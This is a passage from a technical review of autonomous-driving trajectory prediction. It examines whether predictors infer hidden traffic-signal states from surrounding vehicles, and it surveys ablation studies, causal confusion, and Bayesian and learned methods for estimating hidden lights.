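The map also matters to more vehicles than the signals do. The road layout affects any moving car that comes to a bend or junction, but only a few cars at a time are close to a changing light. This helps explain why, on Waymo's data, predictors retrained without a map had average errors 14% and 35% higher than the originals, while leaving out the signals made a difference of about 1%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because most of the signal states in those data were already missing.

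A missing map is easier to replace than missing traffic-signal data. Roads stay where they are for months or years, so a vehicle can use an older map, a coarse one or what its sensors show. It can't work out a light's current colour from yesterday's recording of the junction.

Standard scores combine errors in route and timing, but Li and colleagues also use a score that isolates route error. They compare the predicted and true paths every 10 metres travelled, instead of at equal times, so a predicted path that follows the right route too slowly has no error. At 50 metres, PiH was 1.06 metres from the true path and DenseTNT 1.25, although only 1,038 vehicles travelled that far, compared with 35,121 that covered the first 10 metres. Removing the map should raise this error sharply, while removing the signal should barely affect it. Removing each input in turn from the same predictor, and reporting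 this score alongside minADE, would show how much of each loss in accuracy concerns the route and how much the timing.

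## Whether predictors read intent from surrounding traffic

Recent predictors use the movement of other road users, but nobody seems to have shown that they use it to work out the colour of a hidden traffic light. Most of the evidence fits equally well with the simpler explanations that the predictor is copying the vehicle ahead or extending the target vehicle's own motion.

To state the hypothesis exactly, split the predictor's input $X$ into the target's own track $X_0$ and the tracks of its neighbours, $N$, and leave the map aside. The ideal forecast is then

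$$p(Y\mid X_0,N)=\sum_s p(Y\mid X_0,N,s)\;p(s\mid X_0,N)$$

The neighbouring vehicles appear in both factors. In the first they are obstacles, because a car cannot drive through the one ahead. In the second they are evidence of the light's colour $s$. A standing queue or a stream of crossing cars suggests red, and a vehicle ahead that pulls away suggests green. The hypothesis is that a predictor that isn't given the signal state has learned to approximate this second factor. It need not compute a colour internally, as long as its forecast changes as if it had. Vehicle tracks do contain information about the signal state, since Yan and colleagues could use them to fill in missing states.

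### Three explanations for the same forecast

While a traffic light stays the same colour, a predictor will usually make the same forecast whether it infers the colour, copies the vehicle ahead or extends the target's own motion. In a queue at a red light, for example, the target and the car ahead are both stationary and will probably stay where they are.

*A hierarchical behavior prediction framework at signalized intersections* (2021) treats the target's own state, the vehicle in front and the signal as separate factors when a driver meets a yellow light. A neural network mixes them, so an observer can tell them apart only in scenes where they lead to different forecasts:

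| Scene | Inferring the light | Copying the vehicle ahead | Extending the target's motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car approaches at 12 m/s with nobody ahead, while oncoming cars wait at their stop line | Brakes and stops at the line | No vehicle to copy | Drives on at 12 m/s |
| The target is second in a queue at red, and the first car turns right on red | Moves up to the line and waits | Follows the first car out | Stays where it is |
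| The target is braking for a red light that has just turned green, and the queue ahead is pulling away | Speeds up again | Speeds up again | Stops |

Oncoming traffic is the best test of whether a predictor infers the signal colour from other vehicles. Oncoming traffic going straight usually has the same signal colour as the target vehicle, so a queue waiting on the far side of the intersection suggests that the target has a red light too. Crossing traffic would be stronger evidence of a red light but a worse test, because a predictor that only avoids collisions would also forecast a stop.

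The right turn on red distinguishes between all three explanations. The car ahead has moved off for a reason that does not apply to a driver going straight, and the oncoming queue is still standing. The braking car shows the weakness of predicting by extending the target's motion. *Knowledge-Informed Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction at Signalized Intersections for Infrastructure-to-Everything* describes a similar case in which a slow car speeds up to get through at the end of a green light. A predictor without signal information can easily forecast that the car will slow down or stop.

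### Do neighbours improve the forecast at all?

A predictor can infer the light from traffic only if its forecasts depend on other road users. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, measured this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. The credit for input $i$ out of $n$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\big(\nu(S\cup\{i\})-\nu(S)\big)$$

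Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs without $i$, and $\nu(S)$ measures how well the predictor does when it receives only that group. The formula averages the benefit of adding $i$ over all such groups. At a junction, two waiting cars may provide the same evidence, so deleting one of them would change little, but the averaging still gives each a share of the credit.

On nuScenes, even the most helpful neighbour's contribution to the prediction was close to zero, and that of a random road user inserted from elsewhere was almost as large. The minADE of one predictor, Trajectron++, stayed at 0.49 metres when every neighbour was deleted. Two collections of mostly pedestrian recordings showed the same pattern.

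The nuScenes dataset has no traffic-light colours. If Trajectron++ had inferred them from surrounding traffic, deleting that traffic from its input should have raised its average error. However, the average could hide a real effect on the few cars near a changing light.

The same kind of network does use neighbours when they affect the motion strongly enough. On recordings of professional basketball, deleting the other players and the ball raised the minADE of a modified Trajectron++ by 57% and more than doubled its final error. Makansi and colleagues conclude that common driving and pedestrian datasets are poorly suited to learning or testing interaction. They also warn that a neighbour with a credit near zero may still influence the real motion, because the credit measures only how much the model uses that neighbour.

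Newer predictors depend more on other road users. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) removed all other road users from the inputs of five recent models at test time. One of the models, BeTop, forecasts two vehicles jointly, so its input included only those two.

| Predictor | Dataset | minADE with neighbours (m) | minADE without (m) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
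| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.20 | 1.32 | 9% |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 1.60 | 1.91 | 19% |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.70 | 0.89 | 28% |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.67 | 0.84 | 25% |
| BeTop | Waymo | 0.99 | 1.22 | 24% |

QEANet and LAformer were not given light colours, so some of their gains from neighbours could come from inferring the lights. The gains could equally come from predicting that a vehicle will keep its distance from the car ahead. Part of each increase may also arise because none of the models was retrained without neighbours, so the empty scenes differed from their training data.

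Differences in which neighbours the models rely on make it less likely that they systematically infer signal state from surrounding traffic. Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times from different random starting values and calculated which neighbours improved each version's predictions. The five versions agreed little more than they would by chance. If they had all learned that a standing queue means a red light, they should have agreed at least on the vehicles in such queues. However, the analysis covers all kinds of scene, so agreement could be higher at junctions.

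Keeping only the helpful neighbours reduced QEANet's error from 1.20 to 1.11 metres. Jost and colleagues take this as a sign that the other neighbours mislead the model. That may be partly right, but they identified the helpful neighbours by comparing forecasts with what happened. Selecting neighbours this way would lower the error even if each neighbour's effect were random.

### Deleting road users that should not matter

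*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether predictors depend on the relevant road users. Five people watched each 20-second scene from Waymo's validation data and marked every road user whose presence would influence the driver of the recording car. A road user counted as relevant if any of the five marked it, yet only 13% were relevant on average.

They then deleted either the relevant or the irrelevant road users and forecast the recording car's path. The "change per scene" below is the average change in minADE regardless of direction, so improvements and deteriorations do not cancel out. All figures are in metres.

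| Predictor | minADE, nobody deleted | minADE, irrelevant deleted | minADE, relevant deleted | Change per scene, irrelevant deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.425 | 0.141 |
| Scene Transformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.272 | 0.067 |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.423 | 0.101 |

Deleting the irrelevant road users raised the average error by only 3% to 6%, but the change per scene was 26% to 38% of the original error. For MultiPath++, 43% of forecasts improved. In a few scenes, the error changed by several metres.

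Much of this sensitivity probably comes from emptying the scene. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted equal numbers of irrelevant and relevant road users in separate tests, the change per scene from deleting the irrelevant ones fell to between 9% and 16%. Deleting the relevant ones had 2.5 to 3 times as much effect, so the predictors distinguish between the two groups to some extent.

After the irrelevant vehicles were deleted from one scene, MultiPath++ forecast right turns in the middle of a straight road. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the predictors use parked and distant cars to locate the road, even though they also receive a map. If so, the predictors already infer some scene information from traffic, and they might infer a light's colour too. In a different scene, a version of MultiPath++ that had trained for too long forecast needless slowing after the vehicles were deleted.

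However, a road user who is irrelevant to the driver can still be useful to a predictor. A car waiting on the far side of the junction doesn't influence a driver who can see the light, but a predictor without signal data can use it as evidence that the light is red. The labelling instructions also exclude other evidence of this kind. In a queue of five cars, they include only the one directly ahead of the recording car, although it is the front car that is responding to the light.

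All the predictors in this study received signal states and forecast the recording car, whose own light the cameras capture best. Neighbouring road users could therefore add little information about the light's colour, so it is reasonable to treat the predictors' sensitivity to them as a fault. The same sensitivity could be correct when the target vehicle's light is hidden. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) steers a predictor's attention towards road users that another part of the network classifies as influencing the target. Such designs may well make forecasts more stable, but they could also discard the waiting cars that reveal a hidden light.

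### Looking inside the network

Deleting vehicles shows that a forecast depends on them, but not what the network computes from them. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read from a network's internal values where a neighbouring vehicle would be one to four seconds later. They tested two driving policies, one trained by imitation and one by trial and error, and a trajectory predictor called SMART. In all three, probes could read more about the neighbours' future from the internal values than from the raw input.

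For the two policies, this information often came too late. In simulated collisions, the signal for the other vehicle became strong only in the last second. Removing all other vehicles also made both policies drive worse and leave the road more often, although an empty road should be easier.

The researchers then edited the internal values for one neighbour so that the network represented it as heading somewhere else. This changed the planned or predicted path of the vehicle under study in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error policy and 40 of 64 for SMART. Because only the neighbour's representation was edited, this is better evidence than a correlation. It shows that what a network predicts for one vehicle can change the path it plans or predicts for another.

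These tests do not show that any of the networks infers traffic lights. Jeon and colleagues had to exclude scenes with traffic lights from the policies' data because their simulator could not handle them, and the edits concerned vehicles that might get in each other's way. A network could pass all the tests by avoiding collisions.

### Causal confusion

Causal confusion occurs when a network trained to imitate people acts on something that accompanies the cause of their behaviour rather than on the cause itself. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the indicator is on. This rule fits the recordings almost perfectly but fails on the road, because the indicator comes on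 only after someone has braked.

The network can learn only $p(A\mid X)$ from recordings alone, which is the probability of action $A$ when the scene looks like $X$. To handle new conditions, it needs $p(A\mid do(X))$, the probability of that action if somebody set $X$ by hand. These can differ because switching on the indicator by hand would not make a driver brake, even if indicators and braking often occur together in the recordings.

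The error can fail to show up in ordinary test scores. de Haan and colleagues cite experiments in which Wang and others compared two driving networks in a video game, one that received the car's past positions and one that did not. The network with past positions matched held-out recordings better, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions.

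Extending the target's own motion is closely related. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies networks that learn to repeat their previous action, which is usually right because people rarely change what they are doing. Similarly, a driving network that receives its own speed can learn that a stopped car stays stopped. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that both problems remain hazards and that nobody has shown that a remedy for one such problem works on another.

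These failures are worst when a network controls the car, because each mistake changes the network's next input. A predictor that makes a single forecast from recorded tracks has no such feedback, but one that builds its forecast step by step does. Even without feedback, a predictor that relies on a misleading correlation can fail when conditions change, as they do at a junction whenever the light changes.

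A leading and a following car tend to stop and go together, partly because the leader blocks the follower and partly because both drivers respond to the same light. If cars leave a long queue every two seconds during a 30-second green, 15 cross and the sixteenth stops. Of the 15 cars whose leader crosses, 14 also cross, so the rule "do what the car ahead did" is right 93% of the time. It fails only for the sixteenth car, which meets the red light. A self-driving vehicle waiting on the side road for the next green needs that car's forecast more than the other 14.

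Seff, Cera and colleagues make a related point in *MotionLM*, which describes a Waymo predictor. A model can learn that a leading and a trailing car slow down together without learning which one makes the other slow. In their example, a self-driving vehicle is stopped behind another car, and its planner uses the model to predict what would happen if the vehicle moved forward. A model that relies on the correlation may predict that the car ahead will move too, which makes the plan look safe even though the vehicle would hit that car.

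MotionLM reduces this problem by forecasting all vehicles in half-second steps, so that each can respond only to what the others have already done. Compared with forecasts made without any information about the other vehicle's future, this method raised the main ranking score by 3.7%, while giving the predictor the other vehicle's entire future path raised it by 8.2%. Seff and colleagues attribute the larger gain mostly to forecasts that would make no sense as reactions. A predictor can therefore score higher by using the wrong correlation.

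Putting events in the right order does not account for a traffic light that affects both cars but is missing from the input. Seff and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved common causes limit what their model can learn, and they do not claim that it represents causes directly.

### The case for inference

The closest thing to a positive test is an experiment in which Kumar and colleagues changed a visible red light to green by hand. Their network and an earlier one, SpAGNN, both forecast that a car waiting at that light would set off. Only their network also forecast that a car in the opposing lane would set off, a change in the right direction even though that car's own light was unknown.

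The evidence in this test came from another light, not from the movement of traffic. The test also covered only one scene, and the network had a module trained specifically to estimate unknown lights. It shows that a predictor can learn how the colours of the lights at a junction are related. The hypothesis also requires a predictor to learn from vehicle movements what colour a light is showing.

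The same study's accuracy figures are at least consistent with this. On nuScenes, where every light was unknown, its network had an average error of 1.89 metres, 15% lower than the 2.22 metres of RasterNet, which does not model interaction. On the study's own data, which include light colours, its error was 22% lower than RasterNet's overall and 28% lower for vehicles whose average speed changed by at least 5 m/s, a group that should include many vehicles stopping or setting off at lights.

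These networks differ in more than their treatment of interaction, so we cannot attribute the whole gain to reading other traffic. The module for estimating lights barely changed the average error, which was 1.67 metres with it and 1.68 without. This is weak evidence against inference, because the rest of the network could have used the same clues without a separate module.

MotionLM's forecasts for different vehicles also fit together better when the modelled vehicles can respond to each other. When Seff and colleagues prevented these responses during the forecast, the predicted paths overlapped 38% more often. However, collision avoidance alone is enough to explain the difference.

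### A test that would decide the matter

A decisive test would change only the evidence about the light and leave the target vehicle and the vehicle ahead as they were. Researchers would train a predictor on the map and all tracks but no signal states, and repeat the training several times because Jost and colleagues found large differences between runs. They would test it at junctions where the signal controller had logged the true colours, because labels inferred from traffic would already assume the link between traffic and signal that the test is meant to examine.

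The main comparison would use the lone car approaching at 12 m/s, before its driver has begun to react. In one version of the scene, oncoming cars wait at their stop line ($N_{\text{wait}}$). In the other, they drive straight through ($N_{\text{go}}$). The quantity to measure is

$$\Delta=P(\text{stop}\mid X_0,N_{\text{wait}})-P(\text{stop}\mid X_0,N_{\text{go}})$$

A predictor that only extends the target's motion gives $\Delta=0$, and so does one that only copies the vehicle ahead, because the target has no vehicle ahead of it. If the target goes straight, collision avoidance cannot explain a nonzero $\Delta$ either, because the oncoming cars never cross its path. The correct value of $\Delta$ can be calculated from the controller's log. For example, if drivers obey the lights and the target's light is red in 90% of the moments when oncoming cars wait and 10% of the moments when they drive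 through, $\Delta$ should be 80 percentage points.

The test needs a control, because predictors also react to traffic changes that are unrelated to the signal. Researchers could move the same oncoming cars to a parallel road that the light does not govern. If the forecast shifted just as much, the predictor would be responding to the amount of moving traffic nearby. Edited scenes can also differ from real traffic in ways that affect the forecast, so researchers should repeat the comparison on pairs of real recordings in which the target vehicle has the same speed and distance from the stop line.

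A shift in the correct direction should improve the negative log-likelihood of what the drivers did, though it might leave minADE unchanged. The right-turn-on-red scene would then show how much the same predictor also copies the vehicle ahead.

Probing a predictor's internal values could show whether they encode the light's colour, but not whether the predictor uses it. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) points out that a network may contain information that it does not use. *Words in Motion* (2024) offers a way to check whether the information affects the forecast. It calculates the difference between a predictor's internal values in scenes with opposite features, then adds a scaled version of that difference to the internal values for a new scene to steer the forecast.

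Researchers could do this with red and green scenes, but the difference might represent "stopping" rather than "red". Forecasts for cars waiting on the side road would help show which it represents. If it represents red on the main road, adding it should change the forecasts so that main-road cars stop and side-road cars are more likely to set off. If it represents stopping, the side-road cars should be forecast to stay where they are.

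## Working out a hidden signal from how other vehicles move

Some systems estimate a hidden signal explicitly by calculating the probability of each colour from how traffic moves. Two of them, without any reading of the light, gave the right colour in 72% and 74% of test moments at real junctions. The calculated probabilities are the weights $p(s\mid X)$ that a forecast needs for each colour when the signal is unknown.

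### A Bayes calculation

Suppose a self-driving vehicle is approaching a junction and has no view of its light, which is equally likely to be red or green. A car from the side road then crosses in front of it. If the vehicle's own light is red, the side road probably has green, and the chance of such a crossing in the next few seconds is 0.60. If its own light is green, the other driver must be running a red light, and the chance is 0.02. Bayes' rule gives

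$$P(\text{green}\mid\text{crossing})=\frac{0.5\times0.02}{0.5\times0.02+0.5\times0.60}\approx 3\%$$

One car is enough to make it about 97% likely that the hidden signal is red. This result depends heavily on the smaller probability, which allows for drivers running red lights. If they did so often enough to raise it to 0.10, the chance of green would rise from about 3% to 14%. If the designer set that probability to zero, a single red-light runner would reduce the chance of green to zero, and no later evidence could raise it.

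The absence of a crossing car is also evidence of the signal's color. Its probability is 0.40 under red and 0.98 under green, so observing it raises the probability of green to 71%.

With several cars, the estimator can multiply the ratios if the drivers act independently given the signal's colour. Two crossing cars would then favour red by 900 to 1. That ratio is too high if the second driver simply followed the first.

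The idea of inferring a signal's state from how other vehicles move predates most of the predictors that could use it. *Inferring state of traffic signal and other aspects of a vehicle's environment* (Lombrozo, Teller and Templeton, 2017), a Waymo patent first filed in 2012, describes inferring a red light from a vehicle stopped ahead or from traffic crossing on the other road. It also lists brake lights as a clue and Bayesian networks as one way to do the calculation.

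### Remembering the light

A vehicle that loses sight of a light can first fall back on what its camera detected a moment ago. The usual tool is a hidden Markov model (HMM), which treats the true colour as an unknown that changes in a known order and each camera reading as an imperfect clue to it. The probability $b_t(j)$ of colour $j$ at time $t$ is

$$b_t(j)\propto e_t(j)\sum_i A_{ij}\,b_{t-1}(i)$$

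where $A_{ij}$ is the probability that the light changes from colour $i$ to colour $j$ between two frames, and $e_t(j)$ measures how well the current image fits colour $j$.

*aUToLights* (Wu, Amenta and colleagues, 2023) uses such a filter in the University of Toronto's self-driving car. The filter corrects single misreadings and bridges short gaps, but the software discards a light's state after 15 frames without a detection, or half a second at 30 frames per second. A truck can block the view for much longer, and the last colour seen becomes less useful as time passes.

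### Agent-aware state estimation

Parr, Khatri and colleagues (2021), in *Agent-Aware State Estimation in Autonomous Vehicles*, add the behaviour of surrounding drivers to this filter. Their model's single shared light state consists of two colours, one for the self-driving vehicle's direction of travel and one for the crossing road. Forbidden pairs, such as green for both, have zero probability. The estimate therefore includes the lights facing cars on the crossing road, which a predictor needs but the vehicle's cameras usually cannot detect.

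Each vehicle's local state combines one of four positions (at the junction, turning left, driving straight or turning right) with one of three speed bands. A driver model, called a policy, gives the probability of each steering and pedal action for every combination of light and local state. Parr and colleagues wrote this policy by hand, assuming that drivers behave rather randomly but mostly obey the law.

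A dynamic Bayesian network, which is a chain of probabilities repeated at each time step, connects these parts. Let $s_t$ be the light state, $c_t$ the camera's reading of it, $l_{i,t}$ the local state of vehicle $i$, $o_{i,t}$ the measurement of that state and $a_{i,t}$ the driver's action. The joint probability is a product over time steps of

$$p(s_t\mid s_{t-1})\,p(c_t\mid s_t)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_t,l_{i,t})\;p(l_{i,t+1}\mid l_{i,t},a_{i,t})\;p(o_{i,t}\mid l_{i,t})$$

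The first two factors make up the light-only HMM. The light tends to keep its colour from one step to the next, occasionally moves to the next colour in the sequence, and almost never skips one. The remaining factors add the vehicles. Under the policy $\pi$, a car on the crossing road is likely to speed up into the junction only when that road has green, so observing this shifts probability towards red for the self-driving vehicle. When the camera reading is missing, $p(c_t\mid s_t)$ is left out and all the new evidence comes from the vehicles.

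The vehicles affect each other only through the light, so each one adds a separate factor. For $t$ time steps, $n$ vehicles and at most $k$ values per variable, computing time grows as $tnk^2$, so it is linear in the number of vehicles. Tracking every combination of local states instead would mean handling $12^5$, or almost 250,000, combinations for five vehicles with 12 states each.

Each vehicle added about 40 milliseconds of processing time on a desktop processor. If every update takes that long per vehicle, ten vehicles take at least 0.4 seconds, during which a lidar running at 10 Hz delivers four new scans. The software was written in Python, so a faster version should be possible.

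The independence assumption is false for a car stuck behind another, because the stuck car stands still whatever colour the signal is. Parr and colleagues therefore leave out any vehicle whose path is blocked or that is reacting to a pedestrian. In a queue, this removes most of the cars, and the system has to detect what is blocking them.

### The test on Argoverse

Parr and colleagues tested the method on 21 difficult scenarios from Argoverse 1, each at a four-way junction with traffic lights. The dataset has no signal states, so they labelled the colours by hand. They then deleted some of the camera's readings of the light and compared the method with an HMM that used only the remaining readings. The table gives the percentage of correct colours across 3,762 lidar frames, or a little over six minutes of driving.

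| Readings deleted | Start hidden, with vehicles | Start hidden, light only | End hidden, with vehicles | End hidden, light only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2 | 88.1 | 90.2 | 88.1 |
| 20% | 86.4 | 76.9 | 88.7 | 86.4 |
| 40% | 83.0 | 64.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| 60% | 80.0 | 51.7 | 83.8 | 73.0 |
| 80% | 75.4 | 40.5 | 81.9 | 67.6 |
| 100% | 74.0 | – | 74.0 | – |

Vehicle motion helps most when the light is hidden from the start, because the light-only model then has no earlier reading to carry forward. When readings were deleted at random, vehicle motion made little difference. With 80% of readings deleted, the light-only model was slightly better (85.9% against 84.9%), since it seldom had to fill gaps of more than a few frames.

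Parr and colleagues argue that adding vehicles can only improve the estimate. This is true if the driver model is correct, but the light-only model also did better than the model with vehicles when the last 40% of readings were hidden, so the hand-written driver policy must sometimes make the estimate worse.

A model that always answered green might have come close to the 74% accuracy reached without any readings, because the light was apparently green or yellow in about 70% of frames. This estimate is based on the light-only model, which always answers red when it has no readings and whose scores with a hidden start fit a light that was red in about 30% of frames. With 80% hidden, for instance, $0.8\times0.29+0.2\times0.88\approx0.41$, which matches the table. The comparison does not include an always-green baseline or separate accuracy figures for red and green.

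In one recording, however, a constant guess could not have produced the result. Sun glare hid the light from the detector for nine seconds. The light turned green two seconds into the glare, and the first driver reacted two seconds later. The estimate changed to green a few seconds after the light did, while a vehicle relying on the camera alone would have remained stopped.

The method achieved these results with the advantage of Argoverse's annotated vehicle positions, which are cleaner than the tracks a vehicle produces while driving.

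### Learning the link between motion and colour

A network can learn from labelled examples how drivers respond to each colour, so nobody has to write the driver model by hand. Campbell (2016), in *Traffic Light Status Detection Using Movement Patterns of Vehicles*, recorded traffic by lidar at 56 junctions in Singapore and labelled the lights red or green from camera images. A recurrent network, which processes a track step by step, estimates the colour from each vehicle separately. The system then averages the results:

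$$\hat p(s\mid X)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}p(s\mid \text{track}_n)$$

In the most realistic test, Campbell trained the network on all junctions but one and tested it on the one left out. The network could use only what the vehicle had observed so far. Accuracy was 72% when at least one vehicle was in view, 84% with at least two and 88% with at least three. Many of the errors came from moments when only one vehicle was in view.

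Campbell also reports almost 98% accuracy for a simpler method, which gives each track the colour of the most similar track in the training data. That test used complete tracks, apparently with the same junctions in training and testing, so it provides little evidence of how accurate the method would be for a vehicle arriving at a new junction.

Averaging also wastes evidence. If the motion of each of two vehicles implies a 90% probability of green, the average is 90%, whereas Bayes' rule with even starting odds and independent drivers gives almost 99%. An uninformative third vehicle, at 50%, would lower the average to 77% but leave the Bayes result unchanged. Averaging does limit the damage when one of several tracks is badly wrong. In one recording, the tracking software apparently mistook pedestrians crossing in front of the stopped vehicle for a car turning left. That was the only "vehicle"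 in view, and the network confidently predicted green while the light was red.

Some newer work still uses fixed rules. *SVBRD-LLM* (2025) aims to identify self-driving vehicles from their behaviour in video. It needs the signal state as context, but the lamps are hard to read from its camera's position. It therefore infers red when the first vehicle in a lane has stood near the stop line for long enough, green when that vehicle crosses at speed, and possibly yellow when it keeps slowing down but still crosses. The colour is then decided by a vote across the first vehicles observed over a short period. The offline labelling of the Waymo and nuPlan data uses similar clues but can also use later motion.

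### Unknown lights in a learned graph

The hybrid traffic graph by Kumar and colleagues estimates lights and forecasts trajectories in the same network. Each vehicle, sign and light is a node, and edges carry information between them. All vehicles are linked to each other, and a vehicle is linked to a light if they are less than 25 metres apart. At each of two rounds, the network updates node $i$ from its own values $h_i$ and the messages $e_{ji}$ from its neighbours:

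$$h_i^{k}=f\Big(h_i^{k-1},\sum_{j}e_{ji}^{k}\Big)$$

After two rounds, information can travel along two edges, so a visible red light can affect the estimate for a hidden light through a car near both. A distant car can also affect that estimate through a nearer car. A small output layer then estimates the probability that each light is red, yellow or green.

Nobody knows the true colour of the unknown lights in the recordings, so Kumar and colleagues train this output only on known lights, then apply the network to the unknown ones at test time. But a known light's colour is also part of its node's input, so the network can get the training answers right by copying that colour, without learning anything from traffic. Hiding the colours of some known lights during training would prevent this copying, but the paper does not describe doing so.

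The training weights distort the probabilities as well. Yellow is rare, so the loss counts an error on yellow about 15 to 17 times as heavily as one on red or green. A network trained this way outputs

$$q(s)\propto w(s)\,p(s\mid X)$$

where $w(s)$ is the weight for colour $s$. The weights imply that about 52% of the known lights were red, 45% green and 3% yellow. If nothing in the scene gave the colour away, the network's best answer under this loss would be a third for each, which makes yellow far too likely. Dividing each output by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1 would correct this.

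Kumar and colleagues don't report how accurately their graph network predicts lights, so nobody can compare it with agent-aware state estimation on accuracy. As the average errors showed, training the network to predict lights barely improves its trajectories. The final error after six seconds fell only from 3.95 to 3.93 metres. Representing signs and lights as nodes rather than as layers of a map image helped more, lowering the average error from 1.73 to 1.67 metres. The light-prediction task may have added so little because of copying, or because only a small share of vehicles have forecasts that depend on an unknown light.

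### People as sensors

A related line of research treats drivers as sensors for hidden road users. Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *People as Sensors*, consider a pedestrian stepping out in front of a car that blocks the self-driving vehicle's view. They use the same rule as in the traffic-light calculation:

$$p(m\mid a)=\frac{p(a\mid m)\,p(m)}{p(a)}$$

Here $m$ is a possible layout of the hidden area and $a$ is what the visible driver does. The distribution $p(a\mid m)$ was learned in part from 1,440 encounters in a driving simulator with five drivers.

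Afolabi and colleagues tested the method on video of real crossings, measuring how much probability it gave to the pedestrian's true position. A uniform guess would give 0.064. The method gave 0.257 when the driver had stopped, 0.080 when the driver was slowing down and 0.067 when the driver was accelerating. When the driver was moving fast, it gave only 0.002, almost ruling out the pedestrian's true position. The researchers note that steady driving reveals little about hidden obstacles and that their data contained few such cases.

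A traffic-light estimator has the same problem with a car that is still far from the stop line. The driver may be cruising towards a green light or may not yet have started to brake for a red one.

A driver at constant speed may have an open road ahead or be moving with traffic. Itkina, Mun and colleagues (2021) handle this ambiguity in *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* by using one driver's behaviour to assign a probability to each of several possible layouts. At a junction without signals, the method classified 72.2% of the hidden map cells correctly, compared with 68.2% for the earlier approach extended to several drivers. For cells that contained a vehicle, however, its accuracy was only 66.0%, against 83.4% for the earlier approach.

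Hidden road users and hidden lights can also explain the same behaviour. In one scene that Itkina and colleagues examined, a driver has stopped before turning left and blocks the view of oncoming traffic. Their method correctly infers that a car is coming. At a junction with signals, the driver could equally be waiting at a red light, so an estimator that includes only one of these explanations will give it too high a probability. Itkina and colleagues suggest adding the state of the lights to their model. *Scene Informer* (Lange, Li and Kochenderfer, 2023) combines the search for hidden road users with trajectory prediction on Waymo's data, but does not estimate hidden lights.

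### Where the estimates fail

On an empty road, the estimator has little evidence about the signal. If the chance of a crossing car is only 0.03 under red and 0.001 under green, as it might be at night, seeing no car cross raises the probability of green from 50% to just 51%. The estimator therefore has to account for how busy the side road is. If it still used daytime figures, it would put the probability of green at 71%, wrongly treating the lack of traffic as evidence of a green light.

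Just after a light changes, traffic still moves as it did under the old colour. In the glare recording, no driver reacted for two seconds, so the standing cars were still evidence of a red light after it had ended. The same happens when the vehicle's own light has just turned green and the last cars from the side road are still clearing the junction. The policy used by Parr and colleagues depends on the current colour but not on how long it has been showing, so it cannot account for either delay directly. Adding the time since the last change would help, but it would require many more light states.

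A turn is weaker evidence of a green light when the vehicle is allowed to turn on red. Suppose a car on the side road turns right with probability 0.3 when its light is green and 0.2 when it is red. The turn is then only 1.5 times as likely under green as under red, compared with 30 times for a car that drives straight across. Campbell points out that a car's position alone may not show which path it took, so the estimator needs its track. Yan and colleagues leave out right-turning vehicles, which is safer but discards some evidence on quiet roads.

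A driver who runs a red light provides strong evidence for the wrong colour, and this is most misleading when no other vehicle is in view. In the earlier calculation, seeing only that driver puts the estimated chance of green at 3% even though the light is green. If a car travelling in the self-driving vehicle's direction then drives straight through, and the probabilities for that observation are reversed, the estimate returns to 50%. A second such car raises it to 97%.

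Protected turn phases, in which a green arrow lets cars turn left while oncoming traffic waits, cause a more systematic error. The model by Parr and colleagues has only one colour for each road. When cars in the left-turn lane set off on their arrow, the model counts them as evidence that the whole road has green, although the cars going straight are still waiting at red. Those waiting cars count as evidence of red, so no choice of colours fits both groups.

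To avoid this, an estimator needs a separate state for each movement and the rules for which movements can have green at once. Research on reading lights by camera has taken the same direction. *One Perception, All Maneuvers* (2026) notes that detecting a light's colour does not establish which manoeuvre the light controls, and proposes a system that outputs a colour and a permission for each manoeuvre. With separate states, however, fewer vehicles provide evidence about each movement, and a turn lane is often empty.

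### When none of the colours is right

When a signal is unlit, an estimator that uses Bayes' rule to choose among red, yellow and green still divides all the probability among those three colors, even if none of them fits how drivers are behaving. Suppose drivers treat the junction as an all-way stop. A car crosses from the side road, and the estimated chance that the self-driving vehicle has a green light falls to 3%. Then a car on the self-driving vehicle's own road goes, and the chance returns to 50%. The estimate is now the same as on an empty road, even though the two cars' movements together show that something unusual is happening.

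Adding "dark" as a further state solves this in principle. Suppose one signal in a thousand is dark, and each of the two movements has a probability of 0.5 at a dark signal. The pair then has a probability of 0.25 if the signal is dark, but only $0.60\times0.02=0.012$ under either steady colour. If such pairs follow each other too quickly for the light to have changed, the probability that the signal is dark rises from 0.1% to 2% after one pair, 30% after two and 90% after three. A vehicle that arrives first has no earlier pairs to observe. The dark state also needs its own driver model, in which cars stop and then take turns. The filter by Wu and colleagues already handles flashing lights, so states can be added beyond the three colours.

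Another approach is to measure how strongly the drivers contradict each other. Itkina and colleagues combine evidence from different drivers using Dempster–Shafer theory, which keeps conflicting evidence separate from missing evidence. For a traffic light, each driver's movements would give some weight to red, some to green and the rest to "either". If one driver's movements give 0.9 to red and another's give 0.9 to green, with 0.1 each for "either", the conflict is $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. With no drivers in view, it is zero. The standard rule for combining evidence removes the conflict by rescaling the other weights, but the software could keep the figure as a warning that the signal may be dark or overridden.

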